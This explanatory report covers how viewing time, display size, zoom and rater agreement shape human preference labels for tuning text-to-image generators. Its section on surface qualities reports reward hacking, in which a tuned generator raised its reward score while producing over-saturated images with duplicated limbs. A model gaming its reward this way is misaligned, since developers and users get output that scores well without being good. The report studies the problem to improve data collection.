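# Viewing time, comparison format and rater expertise in collecting image preferences

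## How image preferences are collected and why the protocol matters

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. It learns from a huge collection of captioned images. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) report that generators trained this way produce distorted limbs, missing objects and styles that most people dislike. Developers therefore often add a second round of training based on human judgment. People indicate which generated pictures they prefer, and developers train the generator to produce more pictures like those.

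A preference label is a recorded judgment that ranks one image above another or scores a single image. The protocol is the set of choices that determine how labels are collected: the size of the image, how long it is shown, the tools the rater has, the question asked, the form of the answer, and who the rater is. Two teams can show the same images under different protocols and find that raters prefer different ones. A generator trained on those labels learns the recorded preferences, even if the raters would have chosen differently after a longer look.

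### From a prompt to a tuned generator

Suppose a generator is given the prompt "portrait of a woman holding a cup of tea" and returns several pictures, including a glossy portrait and a plain one. The glossy portrait has warm light, smooth skin, a softly blurred background, and six fingers on the hand around the cup. The plain portrait has flat light and a dull wall behind the sitter, but the hand is correct.

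What raters consider before ranking images depends on the interface. Xu and colleagues took 10,000 prompts from DiffusionDB, a public archive of prompts typed into the image generator Stable Diffusion, with four to nine images for each. Annotators from a professional annotation company first classified each prompt. They then scored its images one at a time, from 1 to 7, for overall quality, match with the prompt and fidelity (whether things have the right shape), and ticked boxes for faults such as "body problems". Finally, they dragged all the images into five slots from best to worst, with at most two images per slot. The software rejected any order that contradicted the earlier scores. Annotators therefore had to consider body problems before they ranked anything. The work produced 136,892 compared pairs from 8,878 prompts in two months.

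Researchers can also infer preferences from users' behavior without asking them anything. For *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023) downloaded the chat history of a Discord server where a bot answered each prompt with a few images, usually four. When a user sent one back for refinement, the researchers counted it as the preferred image. They gathered 25,205 such choices from 2,659 users. However, a user may have sent back a portrait because they loved it, or because they thought its flawed hand would be easy to fix in the next round.

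However the choice came about, the record that goes forward is thin: a prompt, a winner and a loser. From many such records a developer trains a reward model, which takes a prompt $T$ and an image $x$ and returns a number $f(T, x)$, higher for images that people would probably prefer. For a winner $x_w$ and a loser $x_l$, Xu and colleagues minimise

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(f(T, x_w) - f(T, x_l)\big),$$

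where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference of scores into a probability (the assumption behind the Bradley–Terry model). If the model currently puts the glossy portrait one point above the plain one, it predicts a glossy win with probability 0.73. A label for the glossy portrait then costs 0.31 and a label for the plain one costs 1.31, and training adjusts $f$ to bring the total cost down. The formula contains nothing about fingers or lighting. If glossy pictures win often enough, across thousands of prompts, gloss is what raises the score.

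The last step tunes the generator against the reward model. Diffusion generators, a common type, start from random noise and remove it in steps. Xu and colleagues stop at a random point between steps 30 and 40 of 40, predict the finished picture from there, score it, and adjust the generator's weights to raise the score. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) instead generate 24 pictures per prompt and train the generator to favour those that scored above the group's average. Their reward model learned from about 5 million votes on Arena, a public site where visitors compare pictures without knowing which generator made them.

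### Surface qualities and hidden defects

A surface quality is a property visible at a glance, such as colour, contrast, sharpness or polish. A hidden defect is a flaw that takes time or magnification to notice, such as a malformed hand or misspelled small text. Whether a defect is hidden depends on the viewing conditions as much as on the flaw, since a sixth finger is obvious when it fills a quarter of a desktop monitor.

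Such flaws were common in the images used for the early datasets. Xu and colleagues report that annotators flagged body problems at an average frequency of 21.14% across prompt categories, and repeated content, the next most common fault, at 3.16%. The images came from 2022 versions of Stable Diffusion, so the rate can't be used to judge current generators. It also includes only the problems annotators noticed, with a checkbox to remind them.

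If the two portraits stay on the screen for a second, most raters will take in a face and some lighting, and the glossy one should win. With unlimited time, some of the same raters will notice the hand and change their minds. Showing the images at a small size can have the same effect as showing them briefly. A finger 20 pixels wide in a picture 1,024 pixels across shrinks to about 4 pixels in a thumbnail 224 pixels across, which is too small for a rater to count reliably, however long they look.

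The wording of the task can flip the result too. "Which is more attractive?" favours the glossy portrait, while "which has fewer mistakes?" sends the eye to the hand. Written rules for hard cases matter as well. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, told annotators that an image with more appeal and better fidelity should beat one that merely fits the prompt better, and that a severely distorted image should lose. On the portraits this guidance gives no clear answer, because one wins on appeal and the other on fidelity, and each annotator has to decide whether one extra finger is "severe". The ImageReward guidelines are less forgiving. They give a Spider-Man with too many legs as an example of low fidelity, and a sixth finger is plainly the same sort of error. (The pair is invented, so all these reversals are predictions from how it is built, with no experiment behind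 them.)

Gloss is a legitimate reason to prefer an image, because light and colour are much of what people want from a portrait. A rater who notices six fingers on a hand and still picks the glossy picture as a phone wallpaper has given a valid label. But that label looks identical to one from a rater who never noticed the extra finger, and the only way to distinguish them is to point out the hand and ask again.

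### Why a consistent tilt survives and random error mostly does not

Suppose that 70% of people would choose the plain portrait after a careful look, but 40% of raters stop paying attention and click at random. The plain portrait's share drops to 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 62%. Random clicking moves the share towards 50% but cannot move it past 50%, so the plain portrait still wins, and more votes make its win clearer.

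Now suppose every rater tries hard, but the display leads half of them to miss the hand, and nine in ten of those choose the glossy portrait. The plain portrait's share becomes 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%, and it loses. With 1,000 votes the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so the extra votes only make the reversed result look certain.

A machine learning model can overcome random errors in its training labels but still learn systematic ones. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, a 2008 computational linguistics paper, Reidsma and Carletta simulated 3,000 items with known true labels, corrupted the labels, trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items and tested it on the other 1,000. When the corruption was random, the network's output matched the true labels better than the corrupted ones. When the simulated annotator overused one label, the network learned to overuse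 it too. Applying this result to image preferences is an inference, because a human preference for gloss differs from overuse of a label, but it is a fairly safe one, since a model can learn either pattern.

Random error still narrows the gap between scores, so a developer needs more labels to recover the order. In most of these collections, a single annotator often judges each pair, so errors cancel across pairs and not within them. The training part of the second dataset by Wu and colleagues has 107,515 groups of images, mostly four to a group, each ranked by a single annotator. The reward model still predicted new human choices better than one annotator's choices predicted another's, as it should if training averages out individual mistakes and quirks. More labels help for the same reason, and probably also because they bring more variety. Ban and colleagues found that their tuned generator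 beat the untuned one in 54% of comparisons when the reward model had trained on about 10,000 pairs, and in 64% when it had trained on about 5.6 million.

Tuned generators show the kind of drift that a bias towards surface qualities would cause. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tuned a small generator against Human Preference Score v2, the reward model from that second dataset. The score rose while the pictures became over-saturated and showed duplicated limbs. They also tested reward models on 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with a visible structural fault. Human Preference Score v2 ranked the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance, and ImageReward did so in 68%.

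That difference may not be due to the body-problems checkbox, because the two models also differ in architecture, prompts and training images. Human Preference Score v2 receives every image at 224 pixels a side, so fingers that its annotators could count may have blurred away before the model scored the image. Preference labels also cannot be the whole cause of distorted limbs, because Hong and colleagues also got them when they tuned against an object detector, which involved no preference labels.

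Ban and colleagues found a related trade-off when they tuned a much stronger generator using only a reward trained on votes. An AI judge rated the tuned pictures at least as attractive as before, but their faithfulness to the prompt fell below the starting level and kept falling. They attribute this to the single overall score, which lets gains in easy qualities offset losses elsewhere. Adding separate automatic checks for prompt content, unwanted additions and known exploits repaired much of the damage, and the final version gained 69 points on the Arena leaderboard. A team can therefore correct some faults after collecting votes, but it has to know about a fault before it can write a check for it. A leaderboard based on the same kind of public vote will tend to miss the defects that the original voters missed.

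### What agreement between raters measures

Researchers usually test a set of labels by checking whether raters agree. In this example, three raters rank four pictures for the tea prompt, with 1 as best, and only Rater 3 has noticed the sixth finger.

| | Glossy, six fingers | Plain, correct | Awkward pose | Teapot, no woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Rater 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
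| Rater 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Each ranking implies six pairwise choices. Percent agreement is the share of these choices on which two raters match. Raters 1 and 2 match on five of the six, Raters 1 and 3 on four, and Raters 2 and 3 on three, for an average of 67%.

That figure flatters the raters, because two people who click at random between two images agree half the time. Chance correction subtracts the agreement that luck would give and rescales the rest: (0.67 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.33. Krippendorff's alpha does the same thing in terms of disagreement,

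$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

The top of the fraction, $D_o$, is how much the raters differed, and the bottom, $D_e$, is how much they would differ by chance. For the table, alpha is 1 − 0.33/0.50, again 0.33. (The full calculation estimates $D_e$ from the labels, which would change the result a little in a table this small.) Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and systematic disagreement gives a negative number. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) explains that alpha can also be calculated with missing answers and any number of raters, and that on a rating scale it can count 6 against 7 as a smaller disagreement than 1 against 7.

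Correcting for chance agreement matters most when raters strongly favor one answer. If raters pick the glossy picture over the plain one in 90% of pairs, two raters choosing independently at that rate would agree 82% of the time. An observed agreement of 85% would then give an alpha of only about 0.17.

Two further measures apply to rankings. Kendall's tau compares two rankings. It is the number of pairs of items they order alike minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau is 0.67 for Raters 1 and 2, 0.33 for Raters 1 and 3, and 0 for Raters 2 and 3. Kendall's W covers all the raters at once. The ranks in each column add up to 5, 6, 7 and 12, whereas full agreement would give 3, 6, 9 and 12 in some order. The squared distances of the actual sums from their mean total 29, and the greatest possible total is 45, so W is 29/45, or 0.64. The average tau for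 the same three people is 0.33, so values from different measures should not be compared directly.

The table also shows how agreement can mislead. Every rater puts the teapot last, which accounts for half of the pairs. On the pair that matters, the raters favor the six-fingered hand two to one. Replacing Rater 3 with a copy of Rater 1 raises percent agreement to 89% and W to 0.91, but removes the only person who saw the defect. James notes that agreement shows consistency, not whether raters are judging the right thing, and that tight deadlines can inflate agreement by encouraging superficial judgments. There is no safe threshold either. Reidsma and Carletta found that an overused label could make a network's accuracy look better than it was even when chance-corrected agreement exceeded 0.8, the value their field treated as a guarantee of quality. Low agreement is also ambiguous. Wu and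 colleagues concede that in their second dataset it is usually hard to tell noise from a real difference in taste.

### The decisions, in order

The early choices limit what the later ones can achieve, since even an expert cannot report a finger that the screen does not resolve. A designer has to settle:

1. How long each image stays visible (the exposure duration), as distinct from how long the rater may take to answer.
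2. How large it appears, and whether the rater can zoom.
3. Whether the rater picks the better of two images (pairwise comparison), ranks several, or gives each a score on a fixed scale (absolute rating).
4. Whether to ask for one overall verdict or for separate judgments of, say, appeal, prompt match and defects.
5. Who rates: the users who wrote the prompts, crowdworkers, trained annotators or artists.
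6. How many people judge the same images, and which agreement measure will describe them.
7. What small trial could expose a bad protocol before the full collection begins.

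## Setting how long raters look at the images

An interface can limit how long a picture is visible, how long the rater has to answer, or neither. Under a fixed exposure, the picture disappears after a set time, but the rater can then think for as long as they like. Under an answer deadline, the picture stays up but the rater must click before time runs out, so looking, deciding and moving the mouse must all fit within the same few seconds. Under free viewing, the rater decides when to stop.

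With a one-second exposure, a conscientious rater may still miss a flaw such as a sixth finger. A deadline leaves the image on the screen, but raters have to answer with less certainty. Free viewing imposes neither limit, but raters paid per answer have a reason to hurry, and a logged time of four seconds doesn't show whether they looked at the hand, the face or another browser tab.

### What people notice with more time

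The best evidence on exposure duration comes from an experiment in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025). Visitors to a public website judged whether images were real or generated, from a set of 450 generated images of people and 149 real photographs. The main phase, from February to June 2024, collected 539,749 answers from 37,568 participants. After a visitor's first five answers, the site chose each image's display time at random from 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or no limit. The site told visitors the limit before they clicked to reveal the image, and gave the correct answer after every response.

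| Display time | Accuracy on AI images | AI images identified below chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% | 43% |
| 5 seconds | 77% | 30% |
| 10 seconds | 80% | 25% |
| 20 seconds | 82% | 17% |
| Unlimited | about 82% | 17% |

Accuracy on real photographs also rose from 72% to 77% in the first five seconds, then levelled off, while accuracy on AI images kept rising until 20 seconds. These are averages, and individual pictures differed widely. Accuracy on one image rose from 27% at 1 second to 70% at 20 seconds.

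The right-hand column probably shows the share of images that people misjudged at rates "consistent with random guessing", which is how Kamali and colleagues describe these images elsewhere in the paper. That criterion is looser than accuracy below 50%. If 43% of the images really fell below 50% accuracy, the others would have to average about 89% or more to give an overall figure of 72%. The fall from 43% to 17% is striking under either criterion.

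To find out which flaws visitors needed time to notice, the researchers annotated the 218 generated images that visitors had identified correctly less than 80% of the time. Visitors needed the most time for functional flaws, meaning objects that are built wrongly or could not work, such as slack guitar strings, a backpack strap that merges into a jacket, or garbled lettering on a shirt. Accuracy on images with these flaws was 55% at 1 second and 60% at 5 seconds, and it rose 18% in total from 1 second to unlimited viewing. At 1 second, accuracy was 59% on images with anatomical flaws, such as extra fingers, and 60% on images with stylistic flaws, such as waxy skin or a cinematic look, and it rose 11% for both with unlimited viewing.

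These results only partly fit the idea that people see surface qualities at once and hidden defects later. Extra time made more difference for garbled text, as expected, but it made no more difference for bad anatomy than for waxy skin. Perhaps people already know to check the hands. About 61% of visitors' written comments mentioned anatomy and only 21% mentioned functional flaws, although the researchers had marked functional flaws in 59% of the images and anatomical flaws in 51%. Many images also had several kinds of flaw, which makes the effects of each kind harder to separate.

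The choice of images probably makes longer viewing look more useful than it would be for ordinary output. The researchers picked the 450 images from more than 3,000 because they did not look fake at first glance, and they left out of the analysis any image that visitors identified with more than 90% accuracy. Raters don't need 20 seconds to reject an image with an obvious flaw, such as a portrait with three arms. However, the experiment ran in 2024 with generators already available then. Flaws in newer images are probably rarer and subtler, so 20 seconds may no longer be enough. The visitors had also come to test themselves and got feedback as they went, so a paid rater on the three-hundredth pair of the day may notice less in the same time.

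### From spotting fakes to choosing a favourite

Kamali and colleagues measured how well people detect fakes, not which pictures they like. Applying their result to preference labels assumes that a rater who would notice a flaw when looking for fakes also notices it when choosing a favourite, and minds it enough to choose differently.

Both parts of that premise can fail. Preference raters may have no warning that anything is wrong with the picture, and people like some of the features that reveal a fake. Smooth skin and cinematic lighting count as artifacts in a detection task, but preference raters may see them as polish, so a longer look could leave the preference unchanged or even strengthen it.

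The effect of longer viewing depends heavily on whether raters mind the flaws they notice, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that visitors who notice nothing guess, and are right half the time. An accuracy of 72% at 1 second then means that 44% noticed something (44% plus half of the remaining 56%), and an accuracy of 82% at 20 seconds means that 64% did. Suppose also, as in the earlier invented example, that 70% of raters who see the extra finger choose the plain portrait over the glossy one, and 10% of those who miss it do. Going from 1 second to 20 then raises the plain portrait's share from 36% to 48%. If only 30% of the raters who see the finger mind it enough to choose the plain portrait, its share rises from 19% to 23%. The glossy portrait wins in all four cases, but by very different margins.

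A team could test the effect of viewing time directly by showing raters the same pairs of generated images for random lengths of time and recording which image they choose. The test would be inexpensive for any team that already has a collection interface.

### Earlier work with forced speed

Researchers were using timed judgments to evaluate image generators before diffusion models were common. In *HYPE*, Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019) showed crowdworkers real and generated faces for 100 to 1,000 milliseconds each and asked whether each face was real. Every block of 150 images began at 500 milliseconds. Exposures became shorter after correct answers and longer after wrong ones. This procedure, called an adaptive staircase, in theory settles at the exposure where a person is right 75% of the time. After each face, workers saw four distorted images for 30 milliseconds each, to keep them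 from using the afterimage. A generator's score was the most frequent exposure time in a block, averaged over three blocks and over the workers, with longer times indicating more convincing fakes.

The generators were generative adversarial networks, an older type than diffusion models. On faces 64 pixels across, the strongest of the four, StyleGAN, scored 439 milliseconds and the next, ProGAN, scored 364. The two weakest scored near the 100-millisecond floor. Zhou and colleagues also tried a version that had no time limit and counted mistakes. It ranked the generators in the same order, also separated the two weakest, and took each worker 10 minutes instead of 60.

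The untimed version also gives reason not to take the times literally. With no limit, workers were wrong on 50.7% of the images in the StyleGAN test, so 439 milliseconds can hardly be the exposure at which people begin to recognize StyleGAN's faces as fake. It is safer to use the times only to rank generators. They do suggest that no fixed exposure will stay long enough as generators improve, since people can miss a better generator's flaws in the time they need to spot a weaker one's.

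Forcing raters to work fast is very effective for some other kinds of label. In *Visual Intelligence through Human Interaction* (2021), Krishna, Gordon and colleagues describe a system that shows workers a stream of pictures, each for 100 milliseconds, and has them press a key whenever they see a dog. Workers miss some dogs and press late for others, so the system shuffles the order for each worker, models the delay, and combines the key presses. Five workers at 100 milliseconds per image reached 97% precision, the same as three workers at 1.7 seconds per image, with a tenth of the labour.

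Shuffling the images in each stream cancels out the errors from late key presses, because a late press lands on a different picture each time. Shuffling does not help when raters overlook a sixth finger in a glossy portrait, because those errors all favour the portrait.

### Liking at a glance

Psychologists have measured liking at short exposures directly, though mostly with paintings and photographs without defects. *Gist Perception of Image Composition in Abstract Artworks* describes an experiment in which participants saw 18 paintings and patterns for 50, 500 or 5,000 milliseconds and rated them on scales such as ugly to beautiful. They could tell the images apart on these scales after only 50 milliseconds, most clearly for order and unity.

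Showing images for longer may add little. In *Beauty at a glance*, Brielmann, Vale and Pelli (2017) asked 21 people to bring pictures they found movingly beautiful. The study also used stock photographs, pictures of IKEA furniture and, for comparison, sweets to suck. Participants had each picture or sweet for 1, 6, 15 or 30 seconds. They reported their pleasure throughout by spreading two fingers on a tablet, and after each trial they rated on a four-point scale whether they had felt beauty. The beauty ratings hardly depended on duration (a correlation of 0.10), and pleasure was as strong after 1 second as after 30.

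The experiment had 21 participants and 389 usable trials, so it could have missed a small effect. Participants also already knew the pictures they had brought. Results for exposures under half a second are mixed. Brielmann and colleagues cite one experiment in which liking rose as exposure increased from 100 to 400 milliseconds, and another that found no net rise between 100 and 500 milliseconds.

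The closest parallel to gloss is an experiment on colour. In *Aesthetic Evaluation of Digitally Reproduced Art Images*, Reymond, Pelowski and colleagues (2020) showed 16 impressionist and expressionist paintings to 72 psychology students and to 75 students of art history and design, who served as the experts. The paintings appeared in roughly their original colours or with the saturation turned up, for 100 milliseconds or for as long as the viewer wanted. The extra saturation had no major effect on liking, but on other scales it made the psychology students' responses more positive and left the art students more confused.

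Viewing time mattered more to the experts, who tended to revise their first judgments when they could keep looking. Reymond and colleagues also report an earlier finding that people with more knowledge of art liked brightly coloured kitsch paintings less after viewing them for 500 or 6,000 milliseconds than for 100. If artists rating generated images behave the same way, a short exposure would miss much of the expert judgment a team hires them for.

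*Swipes and Saves*, a paper on the beauty of phone photographs, reports in a review passage that first appraisals become more stable at about 6 seconds. That is a reasonable minimum for judging overall appeal, but it is little guide to how long raters need to find defects. In these experiments, a second look mostly showed viewers more of what they had already seen, but in a generated portrait it may reveal a malformed hand that they missed.

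### Why a fast answer is ambiguous

When raters control their own pace, the interface can record how long each answer took, and it is tempting to treat quick answers as strong preferences. The usual justification is the drift-diffusion model, a psychological account of choice. In this model a rater accumulates noisy evidence for one picture or the other until the balance reaches a threshold, and then answers. The average rate of accumulation, the drift $v$, is proportional to how much more the rater values one picture than the other. With a threshold $a$ on each side and noise of size 1, the mean decision time and the chance of choosing the picture the rater values more are

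$$E[T] = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av), \qquad P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}}.$$

A larger drift makes answers faster and more reliable, while a lower threshold makes them faster but less reliable. The recorded time also includes the time raters need to perceive the pictures and press the button.

| Rater | Drift $v$ | Threshold $a$ | Mean decision time | Chooses the picture they value more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
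| Careful, strong preference | 2 | 1 | 0.48 | 98% |
| Careful, weak preference | 0.5 | 1 | 0.92 | 73% |
| Hasty, weak preference | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 67% |

A careful rater with a strong preference can take as long as a hasty rater with a weak one, so viewing time alone can't distinguish them.

This simple model leaves out hidden defects, because in it the evidence always favours the same picture. Warm light and smooth skin may bring a rater to the threshold before they look at the hand. The rater then answers quickly and sincerely, but might change the answer after seeing the defect in the finger.

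Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, tried to use response times while avoiding some of these problems. Because people differ in speed, they compare times only within groups of similar comparisons, for example those by the same rater. They rank each group from fastest to slowest and train the reward model to give faster choices a larger score gap between winner and loser. For two choices, with gap $s_1$ for the faster and $s_2$ for the slower, training raises the probability

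$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}\cdot\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}.$$

The 1 in each denominator represents a dummy comparison that has a gap of zero and is always ranked last, so training pushes both real gaps above zero. A gap of 2 for the faster choice and 1 for the slower gives a probability of 0.49, and swapping the gaps gives 0.22, so training favours a larger gap for the faster choice. If the group contains only one choice, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula.

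The method matched an ordinary reward model using 61–83% of the data when choices and response times were simulated, but it failed on real ones. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared pairs of written answers, and scored the resulting reward models on a separate benchmark. The ordinary model scored 52.6%, the model trained with response times 47.2%, and a model trained with random rankings instead of times 47.7%. Agreement among the four people who judged each pair was a much better guide to preference strength, and using it raised the score to 55.6%.

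One problem was that the recorded times covered additional ratings and written justifications as well as the choice. Longer texts also took longer to judge. Within a single rater, the correlation between time and the strength of the group's consensus was only −0.08. Kaufmann and colleagues also suggest that some fast workers may have given poor labels.

Response time might still work when raters choose between two images with a single click, because the times would be cleaner. But the method would give the largest score gaps to the fastest choices, which are the most likely to miss a hidden defect. Before giving fast answers extra weight, a team should check that they stay the same after a second, slower look.

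### Choosing a limit

Existing projects give a rough idea of how long raters take when nobody hurries them. For *ImagenWorld* (2026), Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues recruited 22 annotators, mostly graduate students, who spent 30 to 90 seconds on each annotation. To limit fatigue, the team capped the work at 200 samples a week, which at that pace takes between 1 hour 40 minutes and 5 hours.

| Activity | Time per image | What the time covers |
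|---|---|---|
| Spotting a dog (Krishna and colleagues) | 1.7 seconds | One yes-or-no answer |
| Telling real from generated faces, untimed (Zhou and colleagues) | About 6 seconds | One answer, from 100 images in 10 minutes |
| Looking at a painting in a museum (cited by Brielmann and colleagues) | 27–38 seconds | Looking only |
| Rating an image for ImagenWorld | 30–90 seconds | Reading the instruction, four scores and marking faults |

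The annotation time reported for ImagenWorld is generous, but not all of it was spent viewing the image. Annotators also scored prompt match, appeal, coherence and artifacts, and ticked the objects and regions that had lowered their scores. If an annotation took 30 seconds, they may have looked carefully at the image for only 10. The checkboxes probably still made them look more thoroughly, because they had to return to particular parts of the image to fill them in.

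For training labels, free viewing with a generous cap is the safest default. The designers who judged images for the TASTE dataset also worked without a time limit. In the detection experiment, accuracy stopped improving at about 20 seconds for a single image, so the cap for a pair should probably be at least 40 seconds. Most answers will come much sooner, and the cap will mainly affect raters who have left the desk. A fixed exposure of a second or two makes sense when the goal is to measure first impressions, as with pictures that people will scroll past in a feed. Those labels should not be used as evidence that an image has no defects.

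Longer viewing costs more, which creates pressure to keep it short. Rating 100,000 pairs takes about 1,100 hours at 40 seconds a pair, compared with 140 hours at 5 seconds. At $12 an hour, roughly what Zhou and colleagues paid, the work costs about $13,300 rather than $1,700. A cheaper compromise is to keep the answer buttons inactive for the first few seconds. This stops the fastest clicking, but raters can still look away while they wait.

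### Signs of rushing in the logs

The interface should record when both images finished loading, when the rater answered, and whether the browser tab was in view. Without the loading time, a slow connection looks like careful viewing. The patterns below suggest rushing. They come from the drift-diffusion model or simple arithmetic, and no study of image raters has supplied the cut-offs.

- A rater takes as long over an obvious choice as over a close one. In the model, close pairs should take an attentive person longer, so flat times suggest that the pictures are not driving the answers.
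- Fast answers favour one side of the screen. If the software places images at random, about half the winners should be on the left. Among 400 fast answers the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so a 60% share for the left is very unlikely to be chance.
- Answers bunch just after the buttons unlock, or just before a deadline.
- Times fall over a session and the rater also starts to contradict earlier answers on repeated pairs. Falling times alone may only reflect practice.
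- Errors on test pairs with a known, visible defect come mostly from the rater's quickest answers.

To find answers that were given too fast, it is better to compare each rater's fast answers with the same rater's slow ones, and to show a sample of the fast pairs again with a longer minimum viewing time. If the choices hold, the rater was simply quick, but if many of them flip towards the image without the defect, the original pace was too fast to catch the flaws the team was looking for. Deleting every answer below some number of seconds would remove easy pairs and strong preferences along with the careless clicks, and would penalise quick raters.

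## Choosing the display size, zoom and inspection tools

If an image is displayed too small for a defect to be visible, more viewing time won't help raters find it. Inspection tools such as zoom can reveal the defect, but they can also lead raters to reject images for flaws that no ordinary viewer would see.

### What shrinking removes

Suppose the glossy portrait is 1,024 pixels square and the interface shows it at 300 pixels square. Every length shrinks to 29% of its original size. The browser reduces about 1,049,000 pixels to 90,000, so each pixel on the screen is roughly an average of 12 pixels in the file. The last column of the table gives the same details at 224 pixels, a common input size for reward models.

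| Detail in the portrait | In the file | Shown at 300 pixels | Resized to 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, across six fingers | 140 pixels | 41 | 31 |
| One finger | 20 pixels | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| Dark gap between two fingers | 4 pixels | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Height of the lettering on the cup | 14 pixels | 4.1 | 3.1 |

People count fingers by the gaps between them. Suppose the skin has a brightness of 200 on a 0–255 scale and the gap has 80. When the shrunken gap straddles two screen pixels, each pixel is about 59% gap and 41% skin, so its brightness is about 129 (0.59 × 80 + 0.41 × 200). The contrast between finger and gap drops from 120 to about 70. A rater who is checking the hand could probably still count six fingers, but for one who isn't, the only sign of the extra finger is some faint lines. Neither rater could read the lettering.

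The averaging that shrinks the image leaves the warm light, smooth skin and composition almost unchanged. Shrinking therefore mostly hides the glossy portrait's flaws, which biases ratings consistently in its favor, and collecting more votes can't correct that bias.

Some photographs look better at a smaller size, presumably because averaging pixels hides noise and blur. For *Image Intrinsic Scale Assessment* (2025), crowdworkers looked for the scale at which each of 785 photographs, all more than 2,048 pixels wide, looked best. By the same logic, thumbnails would make a generator's images look better if their fine detail is messy.

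The rater's screen may shrink pictures further. Molodetskikh, Malyshev and colleagues (2026) report in *SR-Prominence* that most participants on their crowdsourcing platform use screens of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. Some of their pictures were more than 4,000 pixels wide, and browsers would have shrunk them by different amounts, so the researchers cropped each picture to the region in question. Two 1,024-pixel portraits side by side need 2,048 pixels, which is more than the width of such a screen. In a three-by-three grid, each picture can be only about 300 pixels high after the browser's bars are subtracted, so raters see less detail when they rank many pictures at once. To handle a mix of screens, *Large-Scale Study of Perceptual Video Quality* (2018) used background code to detect each worker's display resolution and gave the full-resolution videos to workers with large enough screens.

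### Tools for a closer look

In a full-resolution view, each pixel of the file occupies one physical pixel of the screen. Web pages complicate this because they measure size in virtual pixels, and on a dense laptop or phone screen one virtual pixel may cover four physical ones. *KonX* (2022), a study of photographs rated at several resolutions, used a custom viewer that corrects for this. If the picture is larger than the window, the rater drags it to see the rest.

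With click-to-zoom, the rater clicks on part of a picture, such as a hand, and the interface enlarges that area from the original file. Enlarging a 300-pixel thumbnail instead would make the hand bigger and blurrier without showing more detail. Each picture in a pair needs its own zoom control because the hands in two generated pictures are rarely in the same place.

The designer can also choose which area to enlarge. Men, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons*, cropped pictures to half their width and height, doubled the size of what was left, and asked participants not to zoom so that everyone would see the same thing. With this method, raters miss any worse fault outside the crop, and beyond some magnification they see mainly square pixels.

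Highlighting marks a suspect region while keeping the whole picture on the screen. A tight outline makes the region hard to judge, so Molodetskikh and colleagues deleted small specks from the outline, widened it with a 64-pixel circle to include some of the surroundings, and filled any holes.

Flicker alternates a picture and a reference version of it in the same spot about eight times a second, close to the rate at which human eyes are most sensitive to changes in contrast. Anything that differs between the two versions blinks, so the rater doesn't have to look back and forth and remember what a detail looked like.

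Artifact amplification exaggerates the differences from the reference. For each pixel, with value $v$ in the reference and $\hat v$ in the faulty version, the software displays

$$\hat v' = v + \alpha(\hat v - v).$$

With $\alpha = 2$, a pixel that should be 120 but came out as 126 appears as 132. If the result would fall outside 0 to 255, the software uses a smaller $\alpha$ for that pixel.

Flicker and amplification both require $v$, which a freshly generated portrait doesn't have because there is no correct version of the same picture, with five fingers, to subtract. A second picture from the same prompt can't serve as that version. The woman would sit differently and nearly every pixel would differ, so the whole screen would flash.

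Edited pictures are an exception, because flicker would work on an original paired with its edited copy. In *SALART-VQA*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used software to repaint one body region of a generated picture, left the rest unchanged, and kept 119 results with a single clear defect. For ordinary preference collection, a team has only zoom, crops and highlighting.

### How much zooming helps

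Image compression researchers can measure the gain from these tools because they know that more compression means a worse picture. *Subjective Annotation for a Frame Interpolation Benchmark using Artefact Amplification* (Men, Hosu and colleagues, 2020) reports a test in which crowdworkers compared differently compressed versions of one photograph. They judged 57 pairs, with 50 answers per pair, first in an ordinary view and then in crops enlarged 1.5 times, with artefacts amplified by the same factor. The correlation between their ranking and the true order was 0.890 for the ordinary view and 0.986 for the enlarged and amplified view. The test used only one photograph and applied both tools together, so it doesn't show how much zooming contributed.

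In the 2021 experiment, Men and colleagues tested the tools separately. They distorted 10 photographs in seven ways, including blur, noise and compression, at 12 strengths. Crowdworkers saw the original in the middle with a distorted version on each side, and picked the side that looked more like the original. In the flicker conditions, they instead picked the side that flickered more. The pictures stayed up for five seconds, and the workers had eight seconds to answer. After the researchers removed careless work, 706,914 answers remained.

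| View | Correct answers | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 77.0% | 2.3 seconds |
| Zoom | 80.0% | 2.2 seconds |
| Amplification | 80.0% | 2.2 seconds |
| Zoom and amplification | 77.9% | 2.1 seconds |
| Flicker | 84.7% | 2.2 seconds |
| Flicker and amplification | 87.1% | 2.1 seconds |
| Flicker and zoom | 88.0% | 2.0 seconds |
| All three | 86.3% | 2.0 seconds |

Guessing would score 50%, and "not sure" counted as half correct. Flicker helped most, but raters can't use it on generated pictures. Zooming alone added three points. Adding amplification to zoom removed most of that gain, apparently because exaggerating distortions that are already strong doesn't help people compare them.

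The tools helped most with the faintest distortions. When workers compared the weakest distortion with the original, they were right 52% of the time in the plain view and 88% with all three tools. In a follow-up on motion blur, 100 answers given with all three tools produced a more accurate ranking of 31 versions of a photograph than 10,000 answers given in the plain view.

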